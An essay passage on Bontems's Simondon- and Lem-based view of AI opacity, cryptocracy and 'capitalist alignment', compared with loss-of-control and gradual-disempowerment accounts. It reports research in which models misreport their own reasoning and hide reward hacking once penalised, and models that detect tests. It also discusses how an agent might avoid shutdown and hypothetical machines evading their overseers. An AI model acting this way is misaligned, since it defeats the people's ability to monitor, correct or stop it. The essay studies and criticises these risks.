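Bontems distinguishes two kinds of opacity. *Weak opacity* means no human brain could reproduce all of a model's operations. *Strong opacity*, which he presents as a hypothesis, would mean the model also works with categories foreign to human thought, so people could not interpret it. Weak opacity is certain but not very alarming in itself, since nobody can reproduce a computer's weather forecast by hand either.

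He then argues for a middle position, in which people have a "translucent" relation to the technology. Simondon had compared vacuum tubes with semiconductors. They perform the same function through different operations, but both depend on asymmetric conductance, which lets current pass more easily one way than the other. Anyone who grasps this principle, which Simondon calls the pure schema, understands something about both. Bontems holds that knowing how the transformer works in principle gives a similar partial understanding of generative AI.

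The parallel between diodes and transformers holds only up to a point. A diode does little beyond what its principle implies, whereas transformers that share a principle can behave quite differently because their behavior depends heavily on the billions of settings each acquires in training. Understanding the principle is enough to dismiss the idea of a little person inside the machine, but a hospital cannot use it to predict whether a particular model will give dangerous advice.

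Bontems also expects opacity to diminish as the technology concretizes, especially if people can compare different kinds of generative AI. Simondon's concept of concretization gives some reason to expect the opposite, because it means that one part comes to serve several functions, which makes the part harder to study on its own. Cutting the fins off an air-cooled engine, for example, would change both its cooling and its stiffness. Language models have an extreme version of this problem. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers consider this one of the main obstacles to interpreting the networks.

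Work on interpretability, the effort to find out what happens inside a model, gives his hope partial support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using a more legible approximation of it. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once, one to estimate the size of the answer and the other to work out its last digit. People can follow this procedure even though schools teach addition differently, so it counts against strong opacity, at least in this case. The team's tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

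When the researchers asked the same model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That should worry Bontems, who hopes that chains of thought offer glimpses of the intermediate stages. Unlike that explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer, but it can also mislead. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

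Chains of thought can still be very informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model which cheated on programming tasks often wrote down its plan to do so, and that a second model could catch it by reading the plan. But when the researchers penalised these plans in training, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. In terms of Bontems's image of a submarine that surfaces from time to time, the model had learned to surface only where it would not be penalised.

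By late 2026 newer models had replaced all of these, so the percentages are little guide to the latest ones. The experiments are still evidence against the idea that transparency comes with technical maturity. How much people can see of a model's workings depends heavily on how companies train it and on whether anyone pays to study its internals.

### What technical culture would ask

Neither Simondon nor Bontems turned technical culture into a detailed programme for AI, so readers have to infer what it requires of users, schools and developers.

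In lectures of 1960–61, which Reigeluth discusses, Simondon described the buyer of a washing machine who wants a second, invisible housewife to do the work. She values the machine because its automatic operation seems magic to her. When it breaks down, the magic goes and she depends on a specialist. People can easily take the same attitude to a chatbot. To avoid this, they would need to know that it computes likely continuations of a text, which documents it has to work from, and that its account of its own reasoning may be false, but they would not need to master the mathematics. They could then guess where errors are likely and check there first.

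Simondon thought that the objects which alienate people most are those designed for ignorant users. Besides wanting people to understand machines, he hoped for an economy in which they would own, choose and maintain the ones they use. Applied to AI, this favours a model that people can run and adjust themselves over one that its provider can change overnight.

Schools can use Simondon's own teaching as an example. He set up his workshop in the school's basement, and according to *Technological Humanism in Gilbert Simondon* he drew on the experience for two articles on school reform. *Introduction to Simondon* describes the political purpose of his 1965 essay "Culture and Technics" as a social pedagogy that would bring technology back into culture. The nearest equivalent to his pupils' television set might be a very small language model that a class trains itself. Pupils could change the training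 texts and see how the answers differ, which would probably teach them more about why models go wrong than a course on writing prompts.

For developers, the relevant distinction is between open and closed objects. A closed object is complete when it goes on sale and can only deteriorate afterwards, while an open one always remains partly under construction. Simondon's example of an open object is the locomotive, which outlasts the car because its makers expect mechanics to take it apart and overhaul it. A chatbot sold as a service is hard to classify, since the company rebuilds it constantly but the customer can repair nothing. A developer who took Simondon seriously would publish enough for outsiders to inspect and repair the system, keep old versions available, and avoid training that makes chains of thought less honest. Publishing that much creates a risk he did not have to consider with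 locomotives, because anyone who can modify a powerful model can also remove its safeguards. A preference for open machines does not determine how much of that risk to accept.

People who understand AI may still refuse it. Reigeluth criticises Simondon's treatment of the workers who smashed looms. They did not necessarily despise or fear the machines, and may have attacked them because they had no other way to strike at the owners. A translator who refuses to correct machine drafts for half her old fee may likewise understand how the model works.

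## Hidden power, and how Bontems differs from the usual accounts of AI risk

The translator knows who cut her fee, but Bontems fears a society in which nobody could trace such a decision to anyone. He takes this scenario from Lem's 1964 non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae*.

### Lem's ruling machine

Lem used "intellectronics" to mean technology that amplifies thought beyond the capacity of a single brain. As Bontems retells the scenario, companies and political institutions hand decisions to such systems, which work as black boxes. The systems learn to communicate with people because this helps them steer society. They cannot explain their calculations in human language, but they can persuade people to accept the results. Citizens grow used to decisions that look arbitrary.

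Governments then set up ethics committees, citizens' juries and parliamentary commissions to keep the systems in check. The members cannot correct a decision whose origin they cannot see, so they can only veto the ones that look absurd or dangerous. A system built to regulate society treats a veto as one more disturbance to compensate for, and eventually it learns to evade the vetoes and manipulate the committees.

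This is *cryptocracy*, rule by systems whose decisions no one can explain. Bontems distinguishes it from ordinary secret government, where a journalist or a court might still expose the people in charge. In a cryptocracy, no one could get an explanation even from the system itself.

Lem's own example, in the English edition in the *Electronic Mediations* series, is odder and more convincing than this summary. A machine that regulates a national economy finds that population growth threatens the standard of living. It decides to secretly add a chemical that lowers fertility to the drinking water, so that people do not turn to wells. Lem then supposes that the designers had foreseen such secrecy. The machine has to publish its plans, and a human advisory body can block them, which it does. Later the machine notices that population growth falls where people take a certain medicine against tooth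 decay, and it reports this openly. The advisers test the medicine on animals and find no effect, because it lowers fertility only in combination with a cure for baldness, which animals do not take. The machine promotes the medicine and the birth rate drops.

Nobody in the example has lied, and the machine has no information about genes. It has only found a correlation and used it, so Lem says it is no "electronic Satan". The advisers usually cannot tell whether to brake, and if they brake too often, the regulation achieves nothing. Lem also questions whose interests they would represent. Bontems stresses persuasive talk, which generative AI has made the most plausible part of the scenario, but the example contains none.

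Escarpit describes a different danger. In *Le Littératron*, his comic novel about a text-producing machine, the joke depends on de Gaulle's France having controls over public life that seem too strong for any machine to upset. In a theoretical book of 1981, he treated the same danger seriously and called it "hyperdimension", a situation in which so much information flows through so many different systems that no institution can control it. Bontems thinks generative AI could make this condition permanent. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, the philosopher Anne Alombert gives the current example of machine-made articles flooding scientific journals and endangering peer review.

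Bontems does not say how Lem's vision of too much control at the centre fits with Escarpit's vision of too little control anywhere. One plausible link is that an agency that receives more machine-written complaints than its staff can read will be tempted to let a machine sort them.

### Capitalist alignment

In AI research, *alignment* means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Bontems uses *capitalist alignment* to describe AI with settings that serve the owners of capital and that citizens cannot change democratically. Such a system could never take production out of private hands or counteract the concentration of capital, even if its own calculations favoured doing so. Its decisions would therefore be worse than they need be. People would resist, the authorities would repress them, and the regime would become steadily more authoritarian.

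Lem reached this conclusion by thinking about a steel mill. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer had proposed a mill whose electronic "brain" would keep it in balance the way a living body does. Lem asked how the owners would react if the brain decided that balance required nationalizing the mill or halving its profits. A regulator can only choose among the states a system allows, and if private ownership cannot be changed, force may be the only way to keep order. Lem compared the resulting stability to that of a collapsing building held up by iron clamps.

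This is a good argument, but it applies to any setting that nobody is allowed to change, including a ruling party's hold on power. Lem lived in communist Poland, where capitalism was a safer example to use.

Bontems infers that the slide into authoritarianism comes from the purpose people give AI, not from AI itself. He quotes Lem's distinction between regulating a capitalist society as it stands and regulating one that people have designed with the help of sociology. But this is only the first of several reasons Lem gives for why ruling machines fail. Another is that a regulator needs people to know only what their own part requires, whereas people want to know about the whole. Lem adds that even in a well-designed society, the machine's goals would match the citizens' goals at first but might later conflict with them. He concludes that decisions should "always remain in human hands". Bontems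 does not report this, so a reader of his article could easily think Lem supported a plan he had rejected.

### Citizens' needs and Multiversalism

In this plan, AI would manage the social and ecological needs of a complex society, while citizens would define those needs through "cyber-democratic" procedures. Bontems expects such a society could be ecological, socialist, libertarian or even anarchist, and that leaving decisions to machines could free it from struggles for power. He does not describe the procedures. If a farmer needs to spread manure and a town downstream needs clean water, someone has to decide which need comes first, and people would probably struggle for power over that decision instead.

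Citizens must also be able to imagine different purposes before they can choose them. Bontems gives Multiversalism, whose manifesto appeared in the magazine *Solaris* in 2025, the role of helping them do so. He draws on the British critic Mark Fisher, who used the term "capitalist realism" for the widespread feeling that nobody can imagine a coherent alternative to capitalism. Multiversalism sets the "yes, but" of critical reason against the "what if?" of invention. Science shows that societies cannot continue on their present path, and fiction supplies worlds in which people have built technologies that respect living things.

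Companies and state agencies already use science fiction to plan products, and Bontems wants to restore the practice's political purpose. He also knows that fiction can serve other politics. Nick Land, the central figure of a group at the University of Warwick that mixed philosophy with science fiction in the 1990s, later treated brutally unequal futures as self-fulfilling prophecies. Bontems calls this a perverse use of the method.

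Fiction can lead people to consider more purposes for a system, but it does not give them access to its settings. A city council that imagines better futures still needs the legal right to change the system it rents.

### Loss of control, misuse and gradual disempowerment

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

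The report lists loss of control under malfunctions, and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Misalignment makes this more likely. The report, as ASIS International quotes it, defines misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". The experts judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but they relied on evidence from before December 2025. They also noted that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to find loopholes in the tests. The part of the report closest to Bontems's concerns is a systemic risk, the weakening of human autonomy, which happens for instance when people trust a system's output without checking it.

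Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are closer still. They argue that people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated bid for power by machines. Economies and states now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state funded by taxes on its citizens has to take some account of them, whereas one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to. Each firm or government that keeps people in charge risks losing out to one that does not, and people's loss of influence in one area speeds up its loss in others.

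*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This objection applies less to the early stages of Bontems's scenario, since an institution can submit to a system it does not understand even if the technology stops improving. The later stages, where the system outwits every committee, do require a very capable machine.

The four accounts compare as follows:

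| Account | The danger | Where bad goals come from | Why oversight fails | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People use AI to commit crimes or attacks | The users | Users rephrase forbidden requests, and developers cannot recall models they have released for download | Layer safeguards and make society more resilient |
| Loss of control | AI acts outside anyone's control | A mismatch between the system's goals and what people intended | Models can spot tests and exploit loopholes | Test for dangerous abilities, monitor systems and report incidents |
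| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state | Competition that rewards replacing people | AI works too fast and on too large a scale, and careful firms lose out | Measure and protect human influence |
| Bontems | Unexplained rule in the service of capital | The owners who fix the settings | Committees can only veto, and the system learns to get round them | Let citizens define the needs that AI serves |

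Bontems agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. For Bontems, a system that perfectly obeys the owners of capital is part of the problem. But Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that already work fairly well for people, whereas Bontems thinks capitalist society is destroying itself regardless of AI. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that the owners themselves might lose power to the machines, a possibility Bontems hardly explores.

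The difference matters most for Bontems's remedy. If institutions respect people partly because they need them, handing management to AI removes some of that protection, even under socialism. Citizens would have cyber-democratic procedures but could no longer halt the system by going on strike.

### Digital minds and the robot myth

Alombert also builds on Simondon, but she is more suspicious of the usual warnings. In March 2023, Elon Musk and a number of AI experts signed an open letter about the risk of "digital minds". In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), Alombert argues that the letter repeats the robot myth. She does not deny that AI is dangerous, but she thinks people should instead ask what happens to minds and societies when machines automate expression, and which companies profit. She recalls that Canguilhem criticised talk of artificial brains for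 hiding decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

Her criticism of the vocabulary is fair, but the argument that people could lose control of AI does not depend on that vocabulary. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running, and the agent compares plans by how likely each is to succeed. Plans in which someone switches the agent off halfway will usually score badly. Unless the designers have given enough weight to human control, the agent will tend to favour plans that make a shutdown less likely. This requires only that the system select actions by their expected results, not that it have a soul or be hostile.

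Even Grba (2025), a harsh critic of AI speculation, describes the argument this way in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writing that the worry concerns the systems' "simplistic reasoning mechanisms" and not an "intrinsic will to power". He objects elsewhere that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. That is probably true, but power can be useful to a system as a means, whatever its purpose. The argument about the website does not establish how capable or persistent real systems will be.

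Canguilhem suspected that people were hiding behind the machine, whereas Lem feared there might be nobody there. Bontems can accept both views, because owners may fix the few settings that protect them while nobody understands the thousands of decisions that follow.

### Shutdown and the slave

Suppose an AI company writes a code of conduct that ranks human control above finishing a task, so its models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Such a code would be a good test of Bontems's claim that people wrongly picture the machine as an obedient slave.

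On Simondon's premises, a shutdown requirement is ordinary engineering, since a model without a will of its own is no more enslaved by an off switch than a boiler is by its safety valve. The question would reopen if some future system turned out to have interests of its own. The code is still unusual in addressing the machine itself. It does so because an AI agent, unlike a boiler, might look for ways to finish its job with its safety mechanism disabled.

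Lem imagined such a code failing. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, recounts the 1973 story *Golem XIV*, in which the American military instils obedience to the president in a computer. The computer announces that it has no interest in military supremacy and does not change its mind when the staff threaten to dismantle it. The engineers have failed to give it the goals they wanted, but it does not rebel or want power.

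People who assume that obedience is enough are again picturing the machine as a slave. "Human control" doesn't specify which humans, and a model that accepts every order from its owner would suit capitalist alignment very well. Bontems would have more reason to ask who may press the switch than to object to the switch itself.

### The rival returns

Bontems rejects the idea of the machine as a hostile rival, but the systems in his scenario look a good deal like one, because they learn to manipulate the people who are supposed to control them.

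His best reply is Lem's example of the tooth medicine. The machine gets around its advisers without wanting to or knowing it, because it keeps searching for anything that lowers the birth rate and they have blocked only one way of doing that. The OpenAI model that kept cheating after it stopped writing down its plans is a small example of this.

The reply succeeds, but defenders of the usual warnings can give Alombert the same reply. Anyone who accepts that a system can evade its regulators without malice has no reason left to dismiss loss of control as a robot story. The reply also makes rejecting the rival picture less useful in practice. A committee facing Lem's machine should not waste time on its motives, but it would still have to prepare much as it would against a clever opponent, by checking what the system does when it detects no sign of being watched.

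### Who checks the needs?

The other difficulty is that the remedy, a socialist system, could be just as opaque as the system in Bontems's scenario, where committees fail because they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. If citizens asked for warm homes and clean rivers, a machine might meet both targets by moving the tenants of the coldest homes out of the city and the dirtiest factories abroad. Lem warned that after a century of rising living standards, every sixth child might have a short tail because nobody had thought to rule that out. A socialist system would therefore still face the alignment problem, which is the problem of specifying what people want and making sure that a system pursues it.

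Bontems could answer that citizens in his scheme would have more than a veto, because they could change the goals whenever the results displeased them, and that a population with some technical culture would notice trouble sooner. He could add that technical alignment does not decide whose goals count. Grba makes a related complaint that AI researchers often assume human interests are compatible when they conflict. These are good points, but frequent correction works only for harms that people notice in time and can reverse.

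A safer version would give AI less to do. Alombert counts decision-making among the activities that people cannot automate and should value more. Lem was willing to let machines handle some economic and administrative tasks and model society. A council could then use a machine to forecast how closing the gasworks would affect rents, question the forecast and vote. Its members would still quarrel over power, including in the ways Bontems hoped to end.
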